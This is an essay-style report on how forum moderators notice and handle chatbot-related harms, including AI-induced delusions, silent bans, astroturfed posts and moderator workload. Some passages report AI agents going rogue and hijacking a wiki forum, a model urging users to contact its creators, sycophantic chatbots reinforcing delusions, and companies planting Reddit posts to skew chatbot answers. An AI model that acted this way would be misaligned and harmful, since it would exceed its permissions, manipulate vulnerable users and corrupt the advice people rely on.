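Not every rejected post comes from someone with a delusion. One page of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from mid-2025 lists ten rejected posts. Moderators turned down seven for relying too heavily on AI-written text, two as difficult to evaluate, and one because they couldn't rule out that a language model had written it. The posts included a proposal for a new economic system and a theory of three-dimensional time. Some of the writers may have been unwell, but others may just have had a bad idea and asked a chatbot to write it up.

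By about March 2026 the "awakened AI" posts had become much rarer. New users more often described machine-learning experiments they had run with a chatbot over several months. These looked plausible at first glance, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. Another kind of post appeared in 2026, when two new users in one week said Claude had told them it was important for it to talk to its creators. The moderator suspected Claude Opus 4.7 because users sometimes named it.

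The decline is as hard to interpret as the rise. Developers had replaced the models, chatbots may have stopped recommending the site, and LessWrong had published a post explaining the phenomenon to the people affected. Some people may still hold the same beliefs but have learned to present them as experiments. For a developer, the suspicion about Opus 4.7 is probably more useful than the totals. Two posts are too few to confirm it, but Anthropic could search its own records for conversations in which that version asks users to contact its creators, and compare them with similar conversations from earlier versions.

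### Harms that never reach a forum

Some harms don't appear in any forum, however carefully its members judge what they see.

- **Private conversations.** The 19 people in the Stanford chat-log study had an average of about 20,000 messages each, counting both sides. A forum post might quote ten lines, and its author chooses which ten.
- **People who never post.** By OpenAI's estimate, the number of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week is thousands of times the membership of the Human Line Project. The two figures count different things, but the gap is so large that most of the people affected have probably never written about it in public.
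- **Other languages.** Both the survey of queue use and the 2023 interviews covered English-language communities, so there is little evidence about how well moderators elsewhere notice problems. LessWrong's log includes a rejected post in Korean about when GPT "becomes structure". A Korean forum may have received many more, and an American developer that reads only English forums would miss them.
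- **Slow harms.** Suppose someone asks a chatbot to make every small decision for them and gradually loses confidence in their own judgement. No single day is bad enough to post about, and after a year they may not remember having been any different.
- **Harms to third parties.** If a teacher marks essays with a chatbot that is harsh on pupils who write in dialect, the pupils may not know that a chatbot was involved.

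AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, can also do harm where no user is watching. In September 2026 OpenAI published its first reports under a new framework for disclosing such cases, covering six incidents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The warnings came from the developer, which suggests that many of the organisations hadn't noticed anything.

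A forum probably couldn't have found most of these cases, because the evidence was in the records of OpenAI and the organisations concerned. But OpenAI didn't always notice quickly either. The four incidents it disclosed in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet it didn't discover or disclose those two until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Developer monitoring can therefore fail on harms that anyone else is unlikely to catch.

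One case was different because it happened in public. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Most wikis have a public edit history, so members could have seen at least part of what the agents did. Reuters published first, but that doesn't show that members noticed before OpenAI's staff did. Still, if agents spend more time on public websites, the volunteers who run those sites will see some misbehaviour whether or not they use chatbots.

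### Communities that defend the product

People may also fail to report a harm because they like the product that causes it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users campaigned under the slogan "keep 4o" to get the old model back. They complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

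The campaigners were right that ChatGPT had changed, and some of them found the loss painful. But a developer that only counted complaints would have concluded that GPT-5 was the faulty model. Most of the "awakened" chatbots in Lopez's survey ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had set out to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, so some of the changes users complained about were probably fixes.

To interpret complaints about the loss of an old model, a developer would need to know what people missed. Someone who says that the old model could keep track of a long novel is describing an ability that may have got worse. Someone who says that it was the only one who understood them may be describing warmth, or a dependence that the old model had encouraged. It is similarly unclear what the user in Zhu and colleagues' study lost when their AI companion turned distant after an update.

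Enthusiasm for AI doesn't always stop people from noticing harm, as the bans on r/accelerate show. Members of a forum about the dangers of AI have the opposite bias and would be quicker to blame a chatbot for a breakdown that had other causes.

### Forged posts

Some posts are marketing rather than sincere reports. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and self-experimentation, said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were posting there so that chatbots would pick up their product names. The moderators called this "AEO", short for answer engine optimisation, in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

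Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts* (2026) explains how companies use such posts to promote their brands. A company starts a discussion with a vague question that people will want to answer. Mentions of its brand then appear in the thread as if in passing, and a chatbot that draws on Reddit may repeat them to someone asking for health advice. Many of the accounts have long, ordinary posting histories, and some may belong to real people whom the companies pay. The moderators banned separate posts on the promoted products and moved the discussion into weekly threads, though they worried this would penalise genuine users.

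The moderators partly succeeded here. They spotted a way of corrupting chatbots' answers that a developer might struggle to see in its own logs, because a planted recommendation would look like an ordinary person's experience.

The r/biohackers case also shows how someone could fake a warning. A company could use the same method to post many fake complaints about a competitor's chatbot, or to fill a thread about a real fault with fake praise. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone has done this, but it would require only the same kind of accounts. Votes can be faked too. Reddit's tools remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), and outsiders can't tell how many get through. Thousands of upvotes on a complaint are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

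Developers couldn't solve the problem by ignoring AI-written posts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and found little machine-written text overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities. They counted only long texts that their detector classified as machine-written with near certainty, so the true share was probably higher. Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, puts the share at about 5% for Reddit in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Some AI-written posts will be honest, and some are useful. For example, Claude produced the analysis in Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code, and much of it was useful.

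### How often a surge in complaints would be right

Suppose a developer tracks complaints about its chatbot and sees a sudden surge. To interpret it, the developer needs to know how often the chatbot really gets worse, how often users complain when it does, and how often they complain when it hasn't. Nobody has good figures for these, so the numbers below are invented.

In a hypothetical 1,000-week period, a chatbot has a real regression in 10% of the weeks. Complaints surge in 80% of the weeks with a regression and in 20% of the weeks without one.

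| Invented example | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No regression | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 surges, 80 coincide with a real regression, so a surge is right about 31% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31

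Weeks without a regression are nine times as common in this example as weeks with one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more surges than real regressions do. That makes the figure lower than the roughly 80% many people would expect from users noticing four regressions out of five.

A signal that is wrong more than two-thirds of the time can still be useful. A surge raises the developer's estimate of the chance of a regression from 10% to about 30%. A quiet week lowers it to 2.7%, because only 20 of the 740 quiet weeks contain a regression. Over a year the developer would face 13 or 14 surges, about four of which would signal a real regression, and would miss one regression. Checking every surge is clearly worthwhile if each takes an engineer an afternoon, but less clearly so if each needs a full-time team for a week, as the Codex complaints did.

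The developer could wait for bigger surges. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only half of regressions but gives a false alarm in just 5% of the other weeks. Then 53% of surges would reflect a real regression. Growing suspicion among users, like that on r/RealOrAI, would make false alarms more common. If they rose from 20% to 40% of ordinary weeks at the original threshold, and nothing else changed, only 18% of surges would reflect a real regression.

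These results apply to faults that begin on a particular date. They would be of little use for AI-related delusion, because there may be no single week when the problem got worse and the affected users may not complain.

#### Two forums that read each other

Waiting for a second forum to confirm the first works well if the second has the same error rates and its members have never seen the first forum. Both forums surge in 64 of the 100 weeks with a regression (80% of 80%) and in 36 of the 900 weeks without one (20% of 20%), so 64% of the weeks when both surge have a regression.

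Now suppose that the second forum's members read the first and always repeat its complaints. The second forum then surges whenever the first does, in good weeks and bad. Its surge tells the developer nothing new, so the probability stays at 31% even though thousands more people are complaining.

Real forums fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Suppose that after a surge on the first forum, the second copies it half the time and otherwise reacts independently, with the usual error rates. The second forum then joins in 90% of the true alarms and 60% of the false ones. Of the 180 surges that appear on both forums, 72 reflect real regressions, so agreement between the forums raises the probability of a real regression from 31% to only 40%.

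People can copy a complaint without meaning to. Someone who reads that a chatbot has become lazy will notice the next lazy answer and may sincerely report it. The observation is real, but they wouldn't have made it without reading the first post. One person who had written down the problem before the thread appeared would provide better evidence than a hundred people who replied to agree.

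## When moderators quietly remove people who seem unwell

Posts on a second forum can't confirm a warning if moderators have removed them. In June 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate told members that they had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media described the bans as quiet.

AI enthusiasts founded r/accelerate as an alternative to forums they found too sceptical, according to Latin Times (2025), so its moderators had little reason to exaggerate the harm that chatbots do. The moderator who wrote the announcement called chatbots "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery) and called the people being removed "schizoposters", a mocking reference to schizophrenia. The moderator also wrote that there were "a lot more crazy people than people realise". The forum also called them "Neural Howlround"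 posters, after a self-published paper about feedback loops in AI.

It is unclear whether the moderators told these people why they were banned or where to get help, or whether anyone appealed. Reddit normally sends an automatic message to anyone a community bans, and the moderator can add a note. Most of the 100 therefore probably knew they had been banned, though not necessarily why.

### Four acts that people confuse

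"Quietly removing" somebody can mean several things, which differ in what the person can find out.

| Act | Does the person know? | Do they know why? | Can they object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent removal of a post | Often not | No | Only if they notice |
| Hidden restriction on an account | No | No | Only if they find out |
| Ban without a reason | Yes | No | Yes, but they must guess what to answer |
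| Explained ban with a pointer to help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) explain in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* that removing a post on Reddit hides it from the community's page without deleting it, and people already taking part in the discussion can still open it. Someone whose post was removed may therefore see it as usual and conclude that nobody cared about it.

A shadowban, or hidden restriction, quietly removes everything an account posts. Reddit's staff impose shadowbans that apply across the whole site, according to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023). A volunteer moderator can get much the same result in one community by setting a filter to remove every post from a particular account.

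Moderators often remove posts without explanation, even when nobody is unwell. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha had planned to study removal explanations in four large subreddits, but dropped r/politics and r/technology because the moderators there hadn't posted any. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Thirty-seven percent didn't understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. A moderator who removes a post by a person with delusions and doesn't explain why may be treating them like any other user.

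### The case for keeping quiet

Moderators have good reason not to diagnose or counsel people. They aren't clinicians, they can't examine anybody, they usually know nothing about the person's history, and a clumsy remark about mental illness could do harm. These are weaker reasons for silence, because a moderator can explain a removal without mentioning the author's health, for example by writing "We don't take posts about chatbots that have become conscious." Banning somebody for seeming deluded already involves a judgement about their health, whether or not the moderator says so.

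Some moderators fear that arguing will entrench the belief. This fear is reasonable, since clinicians commonly advise relatives neither to argue with a delusion nor to agree with it. The closest experiment, Foote, Kumar and colleagues' *Taming toxic talk* (2026), concerns rudeness. Researchers worked with moderators of seven subreddits to contact people who had just had a toxic comment removed. The 893 who agreed to take part either talked to a chatbot designed to make them reflect or were in a control group that had no conversation. About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and about a fifth were hostile. Over the following month, the behaviour of those who had talked to the chatbot showed no statistically significant improvement over that of the control group.

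Talking to people therefore didn't help, but there was no sign that it made them worse. Foote and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which conversations with chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. We can't infer much about delusions from either result, because delusions by definition resist evidence, and it would be odd to have a chatbot reason with someone who thinks a chatbot is a god. But a moderator who wants to avoid an argument can still give a reason in two sentences and decline to debate it.

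Attention might also reward the belief, since a person whose manifesto gets forty replies, even mocking ones, may feel that it matters. This probably happens sometimes, but forum attention doesn't seem to keep most of these people going. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report in The Verge about believers in a mystical "Spiral" whom Adele Lopez had studied. Many of their accounts drew little or no engagement, and some seemed to be writing for future AI systems. James, the New York man who tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, said in the NPR report republished by Michigan Public that he "got dopamine from every prompt", so in his case the reward came from the chatbot. In any case, the worry about attention is a reason to avoid public rows, not private explanations, because a private message gives the person no audience.

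Protecting other members is a stronger reason for removal. Some posts contain prompts meant to bring out the same "awakened" character in other people's chatbots, and a vulnerable reader might try one. Removing posts does prevent people from seeing them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 participants. Both compared members who had offensive material filtered out with members who saw everything. The first trial relied on members' reports, which often came too late, and cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second scored posts automatically as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

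Yet hiding nearly all offensive posts didn't measurably change how often other members visited, how much they wrote or how offensive their own posts were. Hiding a handful of strange posts is therefore unlikely to change a forum much. It might still protect the few readers who would have copied the prompt, an effect that averages over 50,000 people wouldn't show. Either way, the protection comes from removing the post, so moderators can tell its author why they removed it without losing that protection.

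The best remaining argument for secrecy itself is that people can evade a ban they know about. Suchow and colleagues explain that platforms use shadowbans when they expect a banned user to return under a new name. This makes sense for spammers, and could also apply to somebody in a manic state who keeps posting the same revelation from new accounts. Moderators may also have good reason to fear abuse, which volunteers have to deal with in their own time. These reasons support silence after an ordinary, explained ban has failed or when the person has made threats, but not as the usual practice.

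### What explanations do

Most of the evidence on giving reasons for removals comes from Reddit, where researchers can follow what people post afterward. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) applied regression models to a sample of 32 million posts to relate explanations to users' later behavior. People who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. These odds were not significantly lower when the explanation came from a human moderator rather than a bot.

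Jhaver, Rathi and Saha point out in the later study that users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from people giving up. In the survey, however, people who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. Perhaps people intend to return but don't, or moderators who explain removals may run forums that people want to return to. Neither study assigned explanations at random, so the explained and unexplained removals may have differed in other ways.

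*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts got more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when users had received reasons or guidelines. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found something similar in r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum, at least in the short term. Alsup adds that bans, unlike removals, often trigger resentment and defiance, but the study was about removals.

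The Nextdoor paper cites a Facebook study that comes closer to comparing moderation with and without notice. When Facebook removed a comment and told the person who wrote it, that person became less likely to write similar ones. When it only filtered the comment from view, the effect was not significant. This is consistent with people learning only from moderation they know about, but the people who were notified also had their comments removed rather than filtered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the removal.

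#### People who see someone else's explanation

A public explanation could also help onlookers, including other users with similar beliefs. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied people who commented in threads on r/AskReddit and r/science where a moderator had explained a removal in June 2022. They matched nearly 10,000 of these bystanders with users who had posted similarly in the previous six months but hadn't commented in such a thread. Over the next six months, the bystanders posted and replied to others more, but moderators removed their posts just as often as before.

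The rise in activity may be an artefact. The researchers had no record of who read what, so they counted anyone who had commented in the thread as a bystander. Every bystander was therefore active in June, whereas the comparison group only had to have been active at some point in the previous six months, and some of them had probably stopped taking part by then. The result on removals isn't affected in the same way, and it suggests that seeing another person's explanation doesn't teach people much about the rules. A forum that hopes to reach other people with AI-related delusions shouldn't rely on them reading its replies to strangers.

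#### How the wording matters

The largest study is Zhou, Young and colleagues' *Who, Why, and How* (2026), which covers 11.8 million Reddit removals from 2021 to 2025 that came with an explanation. The researchers sorted the explanations by whether they came from a bot, a moderator's personal account, or the "modteam" account that moderators share to write as a group. For each removal, they estimated the probability that the user would then post much less than usual, keep breaking rules, or do neither, which they called compliance.

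Messages from bots produced the most compliance and the least withdrawal. Withdrawal was most likely after messages from modteam group accounts. Its estimated probability was 8.5 percentage points higher than after messages from bots, but only 1.3 points higher than after messages from personal accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally. A group account isn't clearly a person or a machine, which may make an appeal seem hopeless.

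Bots sent 86% of the messages, and more than half of the bots' messages were about "account issues" such as being too new to post. People can fix those by waiting, so they have little reason to be upset. But the difference between senders persisted within each type of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content.

Wording that helped in minor cases could backfire in serious ones. Longer messages and messages that addressed the author directly were associated with only slightly more rule-breaking after an account issue, but with much more after harmful or illegal content. Short, emphatic, friendly messages were associated with less. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 such interactions, but only 33 remained significant after they corrected for running so many tests. Harmful and illegal content made up about 1% of the removals, and none of the categories was for people who seemed ill.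 The researchers warn that the findings may not apply to more vulnerable people. Every removal in the study came with an explanation, so the study can't show what happens when moderators say nothing.

### What silence does to suspicion

People who can't tell whether a platform is hiding their posts tend to guess, and mostly guess wrong. When users post in the subreddit r/ShadowBan, a bot tells them whether Reddit has shadowbanned them and which of their recent posts are missing. Over ten years, 52,539 people made 94,173 checks, and only 3.4% of those checks came from shadowbanned accounts.

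Suchow and colleagues call the other 96.6% false suspicions, which is a little strong. Some people may have checked out of curiosity, and others may have been right that something had disappeared but wrong about who removed it. Suchow and colleagues asked 500 users of the subreddit for their reasons, and 10.6% mentioned a removed post, which an ordinary moderator could have taken down. The most common reason, at 16%, was less engagement than expected. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites another survey in which a drop in engagement was also the most common way people diagnosed their own shadowban. Almost everyone who posts online has had a post that nobody answered, so people who rely on this sign will often suspect bans that don't exist.

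Official denials of shadowbanning aren't conclusive. Twitter said it didn't shadowban people and attributed some restrictions to bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, collected data on more than 2.5 million profiles and concluded that bugs were an unlikely explanation. The restricted accounts clustered among users who interacted with each other, a pattern random faults wouldn't readily produce.

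Quietly removing the posts of someone with persecutory beliefs could reinforce those beliefs. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a report on chatbots and psychosis, notes that people with delusions have long thought that radios were listening to them or satellites were spying on them. Suppose a man believes a company is suppressing his discovery, and a moderator hides all his posts without telling him. He checks from a second account and finds that nobody else can see them. His belief that people are secretly suppressing him is now partly true. He might ask the chatbot what is going on, and if it is sycophantic, it may well agree with the rest of his theory.

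No study cited by these works measured whether hidden restrictions make delusions worse, so this is an inference. An open ban could also become part of the delusion, since the man may decide that the moderators are involved in the plot. But he has at least seen an ordinary reason for the ban, which a relative or doctor can point to later. If the restriction is hidden, anyone who tells him that nobody is hiding his posts will be wrong.

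### Where banned people go

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) covers two communities that Reddit banned and that moved to websites of their own. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation in their posts.

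The effects of removing people may depend as much on where they go next as on who they are. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) contrasts two groups that moved to Voat, a Reddit-like site. Voat was very small when members of r/fatpeoplehate arrived in 2015. By the time followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory arrived in 2018, it already had several QAnon communities. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) infers from earlier research that moving can isolate people and expose them to more extreme material.

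The moderators of r/accelerate banned people one by one. Those people had no shared forum to rebuild, and many may not have known that the others existed. But forums for "awakened" chatbots were already appearing in spring 2025, so a banned user could find one with a single search. Members there would probably agree that the chatbot was conscious and that sceptics didn't understand. Many believers got few replies, however, so the person might also end up in a nearly empty forum, talking mainly to the chatbot.

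Both outcomes look bad for the person, but neither shows that r/accelerate should have kept them. A forum full of people mocking "schizoposters" isn't good for anyone in that state. Some people may also have stopped posting after the ban, slept, and got better. Nobody seems to have followed a group of people banned for apparent delusions, so it's unknown how often each outcome happens. Sending a message that names a better place to go takes little effort and could help prevent the worse outcomes.

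### Labels, mistakes and lost evidence

Other objections to quiet exclusion depend less on predicting what the person will do next. The labels moderators use can put off people who need help. Someone who is starting to doubt their chatbot may search for advice, find a moderator calling people like them crazy, and decide to tell nobody. The word "schizoposters" also insults people with schizophrenia, most of whom have nothing to do with these posts.

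Some of the people banned will also have been well. They may have been writing fiction, joking, or exploring a philosophical question about machine consciousness that serious researchers also discuss, or they may have held an odd spiritual belief that did them no harm. Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a community on the social network Mastodon, faces a similar problem in separating real applicants from AI-generated ones. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* quotes him as writing that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". The moderators of r/accelerate could count their bans, but they couldn't have known how many were wrong unless the people they banned had a way to appeal.

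Finally, each silent removal hides some evidence from everyone but the moderators. The announcement mentioned an "uptick" that month, but a developer would also want to know which chatbot people were using, when their beliefs had begun and what the chatbot had told them. Many of the removed posts probably answered some of these questions, since people who think they have awakened a chatbot often quote it at length. LessWrong's moderators could connect some odd submissions with Claude Opus 4.7 only because they still had the submissions to compare.

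### From rule-breakers to people in distress

Several of the findings above are about people who were rude, careless or too new to post. Some of these findings apply better than others to people with delusions.

The findings about confusion probably carry over best to people who seem unwell. If more than a third of ordinary users don't understand why a moderator removed their post, people whose thinking is disordered will hardly do better. The finding that bots explain removals about as well as humans may also carry over, since a simple reason is equally clear from a bot or a human. But a person who thinks machines are sending them messages might read extra meaning into an automated explanation.

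The findings about behaviour are harder to apply, because researchers measured success by whether moderators had to remove anything else. By that standard, a removal succeeds if a woman who believes she has awakened ChatGPT never mentions the belief again. She may have recovered, or she may have learned to hide the belief, perhaps from her family as well, and be spending even more time with the chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to ask her or somebody close to her.

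This research also provides the least evidence about bans, the step r/accelerate took. After moderators remove a post, researchers can still observe its author's later posts in the same forum, but a banned user disappears from that forum's data and may start again under another name.

A forum could test with little effort whether linking to a support group changes how people react to being removed. Its moderators would write two short messages, both giving the reason for the removal, and include the link in only one. They would choose between the messages at random, then compare how many recipients of each replied angrily, appealed or came back with a new account. Assigning people to secret bans would be unethical, but in this test everybody would get a reason. Collecting enough cases would take a large forum, or several working together. Even then, the test would show only how people behaved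 towards the forum, not whether they got better.

### LessWrong's open letter

LessWrong tried something different in July 2025, when its moderators were facing a steady stream of submissions about awakened chatbots. At the moderators' request, a member wrote an essay they could show to the people sending these. It is addressed to readers who think that their chatbot has woken up or that they have made a breakthrough with its help. The member promises at the start not to be cynical or demeaning about them or their "AI companion", but also tells them plainly that the awakening isn't real.

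Most of the essay explains how someone could come to believe it. A language model starts out as a predictor of text, so it becomes very good at inferring who is writing and what they want. Training on people's ratings then pushes it towards answers they like. When someone asks leading questions about consciousness, the model picks up that they would like to meet a conscious machine, and it responds as if it were one. The essay suggests that the chatbot is mirroring the user's mood, and doesn't accuse it of deliberately tricking anybody. This lets readers accept that they were wrong without thinking that they were stupid or that the chatbot was evil.

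The essay advises readers who still believe in their idea to write it up again without any help from AI, in a few sentences if possible, and show it to other people. It ends with a welcome to readers whose submissions LessWrong has rejected, expressing regret about the rejection and hope that they will stay.

At least one reader wrote that the essay had saved their life. They had named their chatbot and come to see themselves as the author of a brilliant theory who would win rights for machines, and they said they had slowly got out of these beliefs. This is one person's account, written soon after the event, and people who read the essay and dismissed it had less reason to comment. Still, it shows that a public explanation can reach someone in this state, which some arguments for silence assume is hopeless.

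One commenter disputed the essay's warning about flattery, arguing that a score of 100 from a chatbot that usually gives ideas 75 to 85 is real evidence that an idea is unusually coherent. Another noted that the essay tells readers it is for them "if you've experienced the following" and then lists several experiences. Readers with only one or two of these might decide they were fine, so the commenter suggested "one or more of the following". A third thought the essay was trying to address two audiences at once, because someone who believes they have awakened a machine is unlikely to ask whether they may use AI to translate an article.

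That last objection also applies to wrongful exclusion. The essay warns people who write in English as a second language that readers may take AI-polished prose as a sign of delusion and stop reading. A person can therefore fall under suspicion for their style. One commenter asked how moderators decide that a post is AI-written, because a friend's post had been rejected for that reason although the friend "absolutely did not use an LLM", then admitted to being the friend. Outsiders can't check whether this commenter was telling the truth. But the commenter knew the reason for the rejection and could dispute it in public, which a shadowbanned user could not have done.

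Most subreddits lack LessWrong's advantages, such as paid moderators and members who like long essays about language models. But LessWrong needed only one essay, which moderators anywhere can link to. The essay's tone is at least as valuable as its contents, because a moderator who can't write 3,000 words about how chatbots work can still avoid calling people crazy.

### The duty to give reasons in Europe

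In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including social networks and forums, to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict material for being illegal or against their terms. The duty covers removing a post, making it less visible, and suspending an account or part of the service. The Act has applied in full since February 2024.

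The statement must tell the user what the restriction is, how long it will last, which facts it rests on, which law or term they broke, whether the provider used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. It must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. The rule has exceptions, such as one for deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, so platforms can still hide spam without telling the spammer. None of the exceptions covers people who seem unwell. A company that relied on its terms to secretly hide a European user's posts because they sounded deluded would therefore probably break the rule.

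Larger platforms must also give users at least six months after the decision to complain, and can't rely entirely on automated tools to resolve complaints. The Act exempts small companies from running this complaints system, but they must still give reasons for their decisions.

It is less clear from the Act's wording whether any of this applies to a volunteer on r/accelerate. The duty falls on the "provider", which on Reddit is the company. The Act defines content moderation as something that providers do, and a volunteer who enforces a rule that the company didn't write may not be acting on the company's behalf. But the company supplies the tools for banning people, and its sitewide rules require users to follow each community's rules. A banned user could argue that breaking a community's rule also breaks Reddit's terms, and that the company owes them a reason.

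LessWrong's moderators work for the site, so their decisions would count more clearly as the provider's if the site has enough of a connection to the EU for the Act to apply. A hobbyist's forum with no income may fall outside the Act, because the Act covers services normally provided for payment.

Even where the duty in Article 17 applies, a curt notice that somebody broke rule 4 might nearly satisfy it. The article doesn't require moderators to be kind or to suggest where the person could find help, so both are still up to the moderator.

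### What a moderator could do cheaply

A moderator who removes someone over an apparent AI-related delusion could do four things without becoming a counsellor: give a neutral reason, point to help, allow an appeal and keep an anonymous count. The first three fit into a single saved message:

> We removed your post because this community doesn't accept posts about chatbots that have woken up or revealed a hidden truth. This isn't a judgement about you. If talking to a chatbot has been affecting your sleep, work or relationships, please talk to a doctor or someone you trust. People who have been through this support one another at [link]. If you think we've made a mistake, reply and another moderator will take a look.

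For a ban, the message should also state how long the ban lasts. The message is short because people in serious cases seem to react badly to long explanations. The forum should have and publish the rule that the message cites. The message doesn't say that the person is ill, and the sentence about sleep begins with "if", so someone who was only writing a story can ignore it. The link could go to a group such as the Human Line Project. A bot could send the message, but a moderator should decide who gets it, since a filter that looks for words like "recursion" would also flag programmers.

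If a post mentions suicide, violence or stopping medication, the moderator should send the number of a crisis line instead of the template, and report the post to the platform's staff, who may be able to do more. Moderators can prepare the crisis message in advance too.

An appeal only requires someone else to reread the post. If a forum has just one moderator, they could reread it themselves after a day or two. Moderators don't have to discuss whether the chatbot is conscious, only whether the post broke the rule. A moderator who is getting abuse can stop replying after one answer.

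To keep the tally, a moderator could record each removal in a shared spreadsheet, noting the week, the chatbot and version if the author named them, the broad type of belief, and whether an appeal succeeded. The spreadsheet should leave out usernames and quotations, because a list of named people who seemed psychotic would be sensitive health information, and quotations are easy to trace to their authors through a search. The moderators should also record how many posts they removed for any reason that week, so that a busy week isn't mistaken for a rise in cases. They should count people as well as posts, because one person may submit the same post many times.

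## What an official role would cost volunteers

A moderator who chooses to keep an anonymous tally can stop at any time. A developer or regulator that relied on the tally would expect it every month, ask about gaps and perhaps want to discuss particular cases. Supporters of an official role would have to show that volunteers can meet these demands without burning out, losing their members' trust or becoming dependent on the companies they report on.

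### How much moderators already do

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimated how much unpaid moderation Reddit receives. The researchers obtained private logs from 126 subreddits, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 human moderators. The logs show only when each action ended, so the researchers estimated how long it took from the time since the moderator's previous action. If more than a minute had passed, they used the moderator's typical time for that kind of action instead. They used a regression model to extend the results to Reddit's 21,522 active moderators.

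They concluded that moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, the equivalent of about 58 people working eight hours every day. At $20 an hour, the median rate American freelancers charged for similar work, this came to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

Divided equally, 466 hours is 78 seconds a day for each active moderator. But the busiest tenth of the moderators in the sample did 68% of the work, spending between 3 and 40 minutes a day. The logs leave out time spent answering members' messages, discussing cases with other moderators and building bots. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) cites research, including the moderation-queue survey, in which moderators often spent more than five hours a week and many spent more than 20. Five hours a week is about 43 minutes a day, more than the logs showed for even the busiest moderators. People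 who answer surveys about moderating are probably keener than most, but some of the gap is likely to be unlogged work.

Reporting harm from a chatbot would mostly be unlogged work too. Suppose a careful report takes half an hour, including rereading the posts, agreeing with other moderators on what they show and answering a follow-up question. One report a week would take more than three times as long as the average active moderator's logged work, but only about a tenth as long as that of the busiest. The busiest would probably write the reports, because they know the queue best.

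AI-written posts have already made moderation harder. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes disputes over such posts on several sites. Two large subreddits, r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience, banned AI-written posts. On the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, some users complained that their answers had been wrongly deleted, and unclear rules on AI led to a moderators' strike in 2023.

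Language models could do some of the sorting, but Neumann, Turk and colleagues warn in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that a community loses expertise when its members stop applying its rules themselves. Moderators who leave the reading to a model may also miss an unusual run of posts.

A simpler tool reduced moderators' work without making decisions for them. *AppealMod* (2023) reports a four-month randomised trial in a subreddit with over 29 million members, where banned users had to provide more information before a moderator would read their appeal. Many gave up, so moderators saw only 30% of the appeals and less than 10% of the abusive ones, yet they granted about as many appeals as in the control group. A similar form might reduce careless reports about chatbots, but it could also exclude people who are too unwell to fill it in.

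### Why moderators quit

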